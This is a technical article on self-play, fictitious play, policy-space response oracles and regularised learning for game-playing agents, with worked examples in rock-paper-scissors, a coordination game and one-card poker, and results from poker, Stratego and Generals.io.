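# Population-based training, league training and fictitious co-play for game-playing agents

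## Self-play, cycles and best responses

Population-based training, league training and fictitious co-play teach computer programs to play games by training each program among many others. They grew out of self-play, a simpler method in which a program improves by playing copies of itself. Researchers at IBM used self-play to build the backgammon program TD-Gammon in 1992, and Google's DeepMind later used it in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. A program trained by self-play can become strong and still lose to an opponent unlike any it has met. In a cooperative game, it can work perfectly with its own copy and badly with everyone else. Both weaknesses appear even in games small enough to work out by hand.

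### Policies, payoffs and best responses

An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. In current systems the policy is a neural network, but simple rules such as "always play rock" or "roll a die and play rock on a one or a two" are also policies. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the reward it collects. Suppose an agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its opponent plays rock too often. Playing paper then earns more reward on average than the other moves, so the learning rule shifts the agent towards paper. Engineers periodically save a checkpoint, a frozen copy of the agent that stays the same while the live agent keeps learning.

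A payoff matrix is a table of the expected result of every strategy against every other. This is the one for rock-paper-scissors, with results for the player named in the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Rows and columns can also stand for whole trained agents, with each entry giving their average result over many matches. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) treats games as large as Go and the strategy video game StarCraft II this way, so that one trained network counts as one strategy however many decisions it makes in a match.

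The best response to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against it. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is to always play paper. Paper is also the best response to an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper the other half, since it earns 1/2 a game on average, while scissors earns 0 and rock earns −1/2. Large games have too many policies to compare this way, so researchers approximate the best response by running reinforcement learning against the fixed opponent.

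In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time, since every move earns 0 on average against that mixture. Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent can win against a strategy than against an equilibrium strategy. Always-rock has an exploitability of 1, the half-rock, half-paper mixture has 1/2, and the even mixture has 0. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses the equilibrium in place of a "best agent" in games where no single agent is best. An equilibrium strategy protects against exploitation but may not exploit weak opponents. The even mixture wins nothing on average against a player who always chooses rock, while paper would win every game.

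### How self-play goes round in a circle

Self-play trains an agent against, or together with, its own current copy. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues describe it as a loop that repeatedly finds a new agent that beats the current one and replaces the current one with it. One practical advantage is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. An agent that trains against a much weaker opponent wins nearly every game whatever it does, so it gets almost no signal about what to change.

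The loop relies on the assumption that an agent able to beat its predecessor can also beat earlier versions. This holds in transitive games, where each agent has an underlying skill level and the more skilled agent wins. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a non-transitive game. If self-play starts with an agent that always plays rock, the next agent plays paper, the next scissors, and the one after that rock again. After three rounds of training, or three hundred, the process has returned to the agent it started with. Because each new agent beats the previous one in every game, an engineer who tracked only that win rate would see uninterrupted progress.

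DeepMind's researchers describe this as an agent "chasing its tail" in their account of a StarCraft II program, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). They put it down to forgetting: as the agent improves against its present self, it loses the ability to beat versions it used to beat. Real games are seldom as bad as rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they note that few games consist purely of one or the other. In StarCraft II, an expert beats a beginner with almost any army, while between equals each type of army has another that counters it. (Games such as Go also contain cycles vastly longer than three.)

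Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out that an agent which looks dominated may belong to a cycle that the observer has only partly seen. For example, someone who has watched only rock and paper play each other would reasonably conclude that paper is the better strategy and rock is obsolete, until they saw scissors. This is a reason to keep old agents, and to look for new ones that the current champion would never turn into by itself.

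### What a single rating leaves out

The usual way to report the strength of a game-playing agent is an Elo rating, a single number per player from which win probabilities follow. If player *i* has rating $r_i$ and player *j* has rating $r_j$, the predicted probability that *i* wins is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

In the Elo system, a player's expected score is 50% against an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points and 91% with a lead of 400. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and the less expected the result, the more points the winner takes.

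The Elo formula predicts a result from only the difference between two ratings, so it cannot represent a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts that paper beats rock 50% of the time, when it always does. The paper also reports a cycle among Go programs. One variant of AlphaGo, built around a network that estimates who is winning, won 70% of its games against another variant, built around a network that proposes moves. The move-proposing variant won every game against an older program called Zen, which beat the first variant 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to the results of eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of those three pairings.

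Ratings in a cyclic game also depend on which matches are played. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the true win probabilities do not fit Elo's model, two schedules exist that give the same players different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which each player meets only its neighbours in a chain. For example, suppose paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, each 75% of the time. If all three meet equally often, they end up with equal ratings. If rock and scissors never meet, paper settles 191 points above rock and scissors 191 above paper. Scissors is then rated 382 points above rock, which implies a 90% chance of beating it, although the true chance is 25%.

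This matters for training as well as reporting, because some population methods use ratings to decide which agents to copy. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues warn that adding copies of an opponent that an agent beats easily can inflate that agent's rating. Elo still does well in ordinary use. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared ranking methods by how quickly each recovered a known ordering of agents. It found Elo consistently reliable despite its theoretical faults, although a newer method did significantly better on data from Atari-playing agents. The agents in that study were ranked by scores across many tasks, where a general level of ability explains much of the data. A rating summarises such data fairly, but it cannot show whether a highly rated agent always loses to a particular opponent.

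### Fictitious play

One remedy for the cycle is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, whereas self-play responds only to the latest opponent. George Brown, working at the RAND Corporation, described several procedures for solving games in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949), and published this one under that name in 1951.

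Suppose two players have each played three rocks, two papers and one scissors. Against that record, paper beats the three rocks, draws with the two papers and loses to the one scissors, so it averages (3 − 1)/6 = 1/3 a game. Rock averages (1 − 2)/6 = −1/6 and scissors (2 − 3)/6 = −1/6. Paper is the best response, and the past mixture has an exploitability of 1/3, since a best response to an equilibrium strategy would average 0. Both players now add a paper to their records and calculate again. In the table below, a player whose current move ties for best keeps playing it.

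| Games so far | Rocks, papers, scissors | Shares | Next move | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3, 2, 1 | 50%, 33%, 17% | paper | 2/6 = 0.333 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 1 | 43%, 43%, 14% | paper | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| 9 | 3, 5, 1 | 33%, 56%, 11% | paper | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | 3, 6, 1 | 30%, 60%, 10% | scissors | 3/10 = 0.300 |
| 19 | 3, 6, 10 | 16%, 32%, 53% | rock | 4/19 = 0.211 |
| 31 | 15, 6, 10 | 48%, 19%, 32% | paper | 5/31 = 0.161 |
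| 46 | 15, 21, 10 | 33%, 46%, 22% | scissors | 6/46 = 0.130 |
| 976 | 351, 300, 325 | 36%, 31%, 33% | paper | 26/976 = 0.027 |

The players still cycle from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. But as the record of past games grows, each cycle changes it by a smaller proportion, and the share of each move approaches one third. It does so unevenly. Exploitability rises between the ninth and tenth games because the players keep playing paper slightly too long.

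Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her proof uses induction on the size of the payoff matrix and divides play into long stretches. If every row and column is a best response at some point in a stretch, the running payoff totals that the players compare cannot be far apart at its end, and their difference divided by the number of games tends to zero. If some row or column is never a best response during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, which the induction hypothesis covers.

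Robinson's theorem covers the average strategy, and the latest strategy need not settle down. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest strategy is always a single pure move, repeated in longer and longer runs, so an opponent who faces it instead of the average can beat it every time until it switches. An exercise in the UCLA course text *Approximating the Solution* describes a game in which Player I wins √2 if both players pick their first option, 1 if both pick their second, and nothing otherwise. Optimal play earns Player I about 0.59 a game on average. If Player I follows fictitious play and Player II knows it, Player II can predict each choice and pick the other option, which leaves Player I with nothing in every game after the first. Player I's overall frequencies still converge to the optimal ones, but to benefit from them, Player I would have to draw each move at random from its past moves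 so that nobody could predict it. For trained agents, the equivalent is to pick a past checkpoint at random before each match.

Convergence can also be slow. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, shows that fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, starting from an empty record, plays one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on. After 900 games the counts are 280, 300 and 320, with an exploitability of 0.022. After 90,000 games they are 29,800, 30,000 and 30,200, with an exploitability of 0.0022, so a hundred times as much play makes exploitability ten times smaller. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this square-root rate holds in all zero-sum games. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), refuted the version of the conjecture that allows ties between best responses to be broken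 adversarially. Wang then refuted the weaker version with a game that has ten moves per player and no ties after the opening move. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no single polynomial rate holds for all games. In one of their games, with 76 moves per player, making the average ten times closer to equilibrium takes about a hundred million times as many steps.

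These matrices are deliberately difficult cases, and the square-root rate does hold for several natural families, including generalised forms of rock-paper-scissors. But when each best response is itself a long run of reinforcement learning, taking many steps is impractical, so a guarantee of eventual convergence is less useful. Later researchers adapted fictitious play to neural networks under the name fictitious self-play, testing it mainly on hidden-information games such as poker.

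Outside zero-sum games, the players' average strategies in fictitious play may never converge. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) cites an example by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley in which each player has three moves.

### When the other player is a partner

In a fully cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, and convergence is less of a concern. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges in potential games, which include every game with a shared payoff, although *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that convergence is exponentially slow in the worst case. The bigger problem is that the players may converge on any one of several equilibria, and a partner they did not train with may have converged on another.

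Two agents walk towards each other in a corridor, and each must keep to its own left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and score 1; otherwise they collide and score 0.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an agent in self-play happens to start with a slight bias, keeping left 55% of the time when it meets its partner. Its partner is a copy with the same bias, so keeping left scores 0.55 on average and keeping right scores 0.45. Reinforcement learning strengthens the bias, which widens this gap, and the agent soon always keeps left and gets a perfect score. A second training run that happens to start with a bias to the right produces an agent that always keeps right, also with a perfect score. When the two agents are paired, they collide every time. Engineers could not have predicted this from either training record, because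 each agent had found the best response to the only partner it had met.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent, so two players who solve the game separately can play each other without either doing worse than that value. This need not hold in cooperative games. In the corridor, "both left" and "both right" are each equilibria, but the players crash if one follows the first and the other follows the second. Minimizing exploitability doesn't solve the problem. The worst possible partner always picks the other side, and the best protection against that partner is to choose a side by coin toss, which means colliding half the time with every partner. Planning for the worst case makes sense against an opponent who looks for weaknesses, but few real partners are trying to collide, and a cooperative agent can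 fail with a well-meaning stranger who learned another convention.

Updating at the same time can itself keep players mismatched. Berger describes two players in a game of this kind who start out mismatched. Each computes the best response to the other's last choice, so both switch and they are mismatched again. In Brown's original procedure, the players update in turn, so the second player responds to the first one's new choice and they match. Modern accounts usually have both update at once.

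If an agent must choose a side before it sees anything of the other walker, it cannot know which convention a stranger follows, however it was trained. If it can watch even briefly, it can do much better by waiting to see which way the other walker drifts and matching it. Self-play gives an agent no reason to learn this, because its partner always follows the convention it expects. Training with both left-keepers and right-keepers gives it a reason. Cooperating well with a partner never met in training is called zero-shot coordination.

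The three methods differ in whom the agent trains with. In population-based training, many agents learn in parallel, and weak agents copy stronger ones and then alter the copied hyperparameters (settings of the learning process, such as the learning rate). In a game, members of the population typically play one another, so each agent's opponents are changing as fast as it is. In league training, an agent plays a mixture of current rivals, frozen checkpoints and exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses in others rather than to be strong in general. In fictitious co-play, a single agent trains with a frozen pool of partners from separate self-play runs, together with earlier checkpoints of those partners, so only the agent adapts.

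## Poker, Stratego and other hidden-information games

Poker players cannot see one another's cards, and Stratego players cannot see which enemy piece is the flag. These games are a good place to start comparing training methods, because in the small ones a computer can calculate exploitability exactly by searching the whole game for the best response to a policy. In bigger games researchers must rely on match results, which can mislead when strategies beat each other in a cycle. Hidden information easily produces such cycles, even in one-card poker.

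### A game with one bluff

Each player puts one chip in the pot. The bettor draws and privately looks at a card, which is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser. The bettor then either checks, in which case the card determines who wins the pot, or bets one more chip. After a bet, the caller can either fold and lose one chip, or match the bet, in which case the card determines who wins. The table gives the bettor's average winnings per hand.

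| Bettor's policy | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bet only with a winner | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always bet | 1 | 0 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only with a loser | 1 | −1/2 |

A caller should always fold against a bettor who bets only with winning hands. The bettor should then bet with every hand, the caller should respond by always calling, and the bettor should go back to betting only with winning hands. A learner that responds only to its latest opponent repeats this cycle forever.

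The solution is for both players to randomize. If the bettor always bets a winning hand and bluffs with a losing hand a third of the time, a quarter of all bets are bluffs. Calling then loses 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 chip on average, the same as folding. If the caller calls two-thirds of all bets, bluffing loses 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 = 1 chip on average, the same as checking a losing hand. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is the equilibrium, and a policy that always makes the same move in the same situation cannot play it. The bettor wins 1/3 of a chip per hand on average.

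### Fictitious self-play and its neural version

Fictitious play would solve the one-card game, since it responds to the average of everything the opponent has played. Real poker is harder because a strategy in Brown's procedure is a complete plan for every situation, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) reformulates the procedure so that it stores only action probabilities for each situation a player can face.

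The rule for averaging such policies weights each one by how often it reaches a given decision. Suppose one past policy reaches a decision in 10% of its hands and always bluffs there, while another reaches it in 90% of its hands and never bluffs. A player who picks one of the two at random before each hand will bluff in 10% of the hands that reach the decision, whereas an unweighted average would give 50%.

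The exact form of this procedure must visit every state of the game in every round. Fictitious self-play learns from sampled hands instead. Each agent uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response in games against the opponents' average policies, and trains a model of its own average policy by imitating its past moves. The procedure converges even with imperfect best responses, as long as their errors shrink towards zero. Heinrich and colleagues also prove that the learner need not start afresh each round. In the thousandth round, a new policy shifts the average by only a thousandth, so the previous best response falls short of the new one by at most about a thousandth of the game's payoff range.

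Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, gave each agent two neural networks, a best-response network and an average-policy network. The best-response network estimates the value of every action from a memory of recent play, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The average-policy network learns to copy the moves that the best-response network has made throughout training. Its memory holds a random sample of those moves, each with the same chance of being kept regardless of age.

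In neural fictitious self-play, each agent plays its best-response network in 10% of hands and its average policy in the other 90%. If agents played only their average policies, they would produce no new best-response moves to copy.

Heinrich and Silver tested neural fictitious self-play mainly on Leduc poker, a standard small game with six cards (a jack, queen and king in each of two suits). Each player antes a chip and gets one private card, and a single public card appears between two rounds of betting. Neural fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.06, about what the exact procedure reaches after 1,000 iterations. Training diverged when they replaced the random sample of past moves with a window of recent ones, and progress stalled when they raised the share of best-response hands from 10% to 50%.

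Heinrich and Silver also trained DQN, the method behind DeepMind's Atari-playing agents, in ordinary self-play on the same game. Its policy was highly exploitable, as one would expect from a method that always picks a single move in each situation. The average of its past policies did not approach an equilibrium either. They attribute this to DQN agents generating all their experience with their latest policy, which makes the data narrow and causes it to change abruptly, whereas an average policy changes more and more slowly.

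The larger test was two-player Limit Texas Hold'em, which uses a full deck. Neural fictitious self-play lost to the top three programs from the 2014 computer poker competition, by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. On the same scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and expert humans win about 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. Unlike the neural agent, the competition programs relied on human knowledge of which hands to treat alike.

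### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, including early ones that no sensible opponent would use. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let a solver choose the weights. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts each player with a single policy that acts at random and repeats four steps:

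1. Play the saved policies against one another to fill in a payoff matrix.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which players may choose only among the saved policies. The solution is a set of weights for each player.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those weights. This is an approximate best response.
4. Add the new policies to the population and return to the first step.

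In the one-card game, the random bettor bets half the time with either card, and the random caller calls half of all bets. The bettor wins 1/4 of a chip on average, which is the only entry in the payoff matrix. PSRO then adds a best response to each policy. The best response to the random caller is to always bet, which earns 1/2, and the best response to the random bettor is to always call, which cuts the bettor's winnings to 0.

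In the second round, the solution of the restricted game has the caller always calling, because both of the bettor's saved policies then earn 0. The best response to a caller who always calls is to bet only with winners, which earns 1/2. The caller has nothing better than calling, so only the bettor's population grows. The payoff matrix is now:

| | Random caller | Always call |
|---|---|---|
| Random bettor | 1/4 | 0 |
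| Always bet | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bet only with a winner | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the solution of this matrix, the bettor always bets in a third of hands and bets only with winners in the rest. The caller plays the random policy two-thirds of the time and always calls the other third. The bettor therefore bluffs with a third of losing hands, and the caller calls two-thirds of bets, which is the exact equilibrium of the full game. PSRO found this equilibrium without generating a caller who always folds or a bettor who never bets. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, it has to add all three moves because the equilibrium uses all of them.

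Several older methods amount to PSRO with a fixed rule in place of the solver. With *K* saved policies and one live learner, the weights on the opponents are:

| Method | Weights on saved policies, oldest first | Weight on the live learner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0, 0, …, 0 | 1 |
| Iterated best response | 0, …, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1/*K*, 1/*K*, …, 1/*K* | 0 |
| Double oracle | Nash equilibrium of the restricted game | 0 |

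In iterated best response, each new policy is a best response to only the previous one. According to Heinrich and Silver, this converges in finite two-player zero-sum games with perfect information, but not in general when players hold private information. Lanctot and colleagues extended double oracle, a 2003 planning algorithm, from single moves to whole policies. They warned that a best response to an exact equilibrium can be too narrow because it never faces policies that have zero weight in the equilibrium, so their solvers gave every saved policy at least a small weight.

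In Leduc poker, PSRO improved faster than neural fictitious self-play early in training but levelled off at a higher exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues think PSRO levelled off higher because it picks one whole policy before each hand, while the average-policy network in neural fictitious self-play can learn accurate action probabilities for decisions deep in the hand. However, PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents, which suggests that its policies had learned to recognise and exploit mistakes.

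The third step takes most of the computation, because every new policy requires a full run of reinforcement learning. The payoff matrix also grows as policies are added. With *K* policies per player, it has *K* × *K* entries for two players and *K*ⁿ for *n* players. Lanctot and colleagues built a version that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel and doesn't store the full matrix, but it is somewhat less accurate.

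### Three improvements from 2026

The one-card game showed a weakness in step two of PSRO. After the first round, the caller's two saved policies could have been mixed into a perfect defence, but the solver put all the weight on always calling because the bettor's population did not yet include a policy that bet only with winners. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any solver that uses only the restricted payoff matrix and any number *N*, there is a game with *N* strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy.

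Their alternative, Global PSRO, judges a candidate policy by how much it would lower population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the saved policies can achieve against all possible opponents. Each round, a single network learns responses to many mixtures of the current population. A second network estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each response. The algorithm keeps the response with the lowest estimate, plus the strongest counter-policy found along the way.

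The largest test was 13-card Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes. All methods were allowed the same number of game steps. The figures are estimates of population exploitability, averaged over four runs.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with a Nash solver | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
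| NeuPL (one shared network) with the AlphaRank solver | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

Global PSRO also did better than a variant that rewards new policies for being different from old ones. This is one of several notions of diversity that Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) tried to unify in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*. Choosing among the candidates at random removed much of the benefit. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards, the ordinary Nash solver was slightly better. The measure is also somewhat generous, because it evaluates the best mixture of policies in the population, which a player would still have to find.

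Reusing data also makes training more efficient. Standard PSRO trains each player's best response on a separate set of games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) recorded one set of games in which every player followed the current mixture, and trained all the best responses on it. This halves the number of training games with two players and reduces it further with more.

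Training best responses on recorded games of the current mixture worked in Kuhn poker but stalled in Leduc poker, because a best response often depends on moves that the mixture rarely or never makes. Bighashdel and colleagues therefore had players use their partly trained best responses half the time when recording games. In Leduc poker, this came close to standard PSRO's accuracy after 100 rounds, with 1 million training games instead of 2 million. Running every tenth round the standard way closed the remaining gap and, by their schedule, brings the total to 1.1 million games.

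They also prove that if a share *δ* of the recorded play is exploratory, the result is within *ε* + 2*Rδ* of an equilibrium, where *ε* is the error of the best responses and *R* is the payoff range. At the best setting, *δ* = 0.5, that bound is larger than the payoff range, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments, which used three random seeds.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced reinforcement learning with a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At each round they gave it the rules of the game and the source code, or a summary, of the opponents in the current mixture, and asked it to write a program that beats them. In the simplest variant, the model writes one program. In "linear refinement", it gets up to ten chances to improve the program based on its score. In the most elaborate variant, Google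 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system evolves many versions in parallel.

The result was tested in 1,000-throw rock-paper-scissors matches against 43 programs from past competitions, and in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker against an equilibrium strategy, a player who always calls and a player who folds whenever possible.

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average result | Rock-paper-scissors: worst loss | Leduc: average result | Leduc: worst loss |
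|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, linear refinement | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Equilibrium strategy | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

(The linear-refinement row uses opponents' source code in rock-paper-scissors and summaries in Leduc.) In Leduc poker, AlphaEvolve's programs won more on average than the equilibrium strategy because they adapted to the opponent's play. Against the player who always calls, they won 110 chips a match, compared with 62 for the equilibrium strategy. The best poker program's code estimates how often the opponent folds and uses the estimate to decide whether to bluff.

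The comparison calls for caution because the neural baseline was a weak opponent, losing heavily in a game where choosing at random breaks even. "Worst loss" covers only a fixed list of opponents, just three of them in Leduc poker, and a best response could beat the agent by more. Gemini's training data probably also included a good deal about rock-paper-scissors competitions. Hennes and colleagues say that it remains open whether the approach scales to games like Stratego. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop outside games, with one population of programs that solve packing and routing problems and another that generates difficult ones.

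### How regularisation damps the cycle

All of these methods keep old policies because self-play on its own cycles through the same strategies. A competing line of work keeps self-play but changes the learning rule by adding regularisation, a penalty that pulls the policy towards a reference, such as choosing all moves equally often.

The simplest rule to study is magnetic mirror descent. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write it as

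$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\, D(\pi\,\|\,\rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big].$$

Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against the current opponent, and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two policies are. The first term favours actions that win. The second pulls the policy towards a reference $\rho$, the "magnet", with strength $\alpha$. The third keeps the new policy close to the current one, and a larger $\eta$ allows bigger steps. When the magnet is the even mixture, the solution is

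$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a)^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}\; e^{\eta q(a)/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

The magnet lowers the exponent on $\pi_t$ below 1, which slightly flattens the current policy before the update boosts whatever beats that policy. Without the magnet ($\alpha = 0$), the exponent is 1 and the update only applies the boost.

In rock-paper-scissors one can work out what this does to a policy that starts near the even mixture. Self-play moves the policy around the equilibrium in a spiral, and each update multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by about

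$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this factor is always above 1, so the spiral widens, by 4% per update when $\eta = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and the same step size, the factor is 0.946 and the spiral closes in. With a weaker magnet, $\alpha = 0.05$, the factor is 1.015 and the spiral widens again, but reducing the step size to $\eta = 0.1$ lowers it to 0.997. For small $\alpha$, the spiral closes in only if $\eta$ is below roughly $6\alpha$. The policy itself then converges, so there is no need to store old policies and average them.

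However, the magnet also changes the point where learning settles. In rock-paper-scissors the even mixture is the equilibrium, but in the one-card game a pull towards equal probabilities would make the bettor sometimes check a winning card. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet settles near the equilibrium, at a point whose exploitability stays above zero.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego agent, which learned through an algorithm called regularised Nash dynamics. The algorithm starts with a reference policy and changes the game's rewards so that a player who chooses an action more often than the reference would loses some reward to the opponent. It then raises the probability of actions that do better than average until the policy stops changing. That policy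 becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Once the policy matches its reference, no reward is transferred and the policy is an equilibrium of the original game.

The other remedy is to start with strong regularisation and weaken it during training. The steps then have to shrink too, by the formula above.

### Stratego without a league

Stratego is hard for any method because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and learns the rank of an opposing piece only in battle. DeepNash learned to arrange and play its pieces from scratch through self-play, without searching ahead. It reached the level of human experts, though the best humans remained stronger.

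Ataraxos, presented in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), overtook them. It too trains by self-play with no league and uses the weakening schedule, which starts with big updates and strong regularisation and reduces both over training. One network learns to arrange the pieces, another to move them, and a third to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. During a match, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the third network, plays out each candidate move against them, and applies one more training update to its policy for that single decision.

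Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, while Sokota and colleagues say earlier industrial efforts cost millions. Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned a bonus for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. It then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

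A series like this tests fairly well for weaknesses, since a strong player had three weeks and a financial reason to look for them. Training a new agent to beat a frozen Ataraxos over millions of games would be a stronger test, and could turn up flaws that no human would find. The same method produced the first program to beat top humans at Barrage, a Stratego variant with eight pieces a side. It also set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu.

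An even plainer version of self-play has worked in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning or losing. It came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month run on the public ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The version that played best used a running average of the network's parameters over training. This resembles averaging over past policies but takes less compute, and it averages parameters instead of moves.

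### The comparison on equal terms

These agents show that strong play does not require a population, but none of the projects reports training a population on the same budget. Rudolph and colleagues ran that kind of comparison in smaller games. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of decision points each: a dice-bluffing game, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see the opponent's marks.

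"Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games" compared four specialised algorithms with three policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward. The specialised algorithms were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, DeepNash's regularised Nash dynamics and ESCHER, which builds on counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker. The policy-gradient methods were magnetic mirror descent and two general-purpose algorithms, PPO and PPG. Across 350 hyperparameter settings, more than 7,000 training runs and 345,000 processor-hours, none of the specialised algorithms did better than the policy-gradient methods.

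This contradicted a decade of papers in which PPO was a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers had not tuned it properly. Hidden-information games need a stronger push towards random play than the single-player problems for which PPO's usual settings were chosen. They also point to the computation needed to train a new best response in every round of fictitious play and PSRO. DeepNash's algorithm was among those that failed to win, which counts somewhat against the general case for regularisation with a moving reference.

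### What defenders of PSRO can answer

PSRO has improved since the 2017 version that Rudolph and colleagues tested. In large Goofspiel, Global PSRO reached about a quarter of the exploitability of standard PSRO. But Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO only with other population methods, all of which used PPO to train their best responses, so their results don't show whether a well-tuned PPO agent in plain self-play would have done as well with the same 153.6 million steps.

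The same problem affects the evidence in favor of PSRO. Bighashdel and colleagues found that PSRO was harder to exploit than agents that simply learned alongside one another in three simulated games of chasing and pushing. The comparison agents were DDPG and MADDPG, which learn a single fixed move for each situation. This is a serious handicap in a game that requires mixing, and Rudolph and colleagues criticize this kind of baseline.

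A stronger argument for PSRO is that, with exact best responses and a Nash solver, it reaches an equilibrium in a finite number of rounds in any finite two-player zero-sum game. According to *NashDreamer*, no comparable proof exists for magnetic mirror descent when its regularisation weakens over time, although regularised Nash dynamics does have convergence results. The PSRO guarantee is less useful in practice because reinforcement learning does not produce exact best responses.

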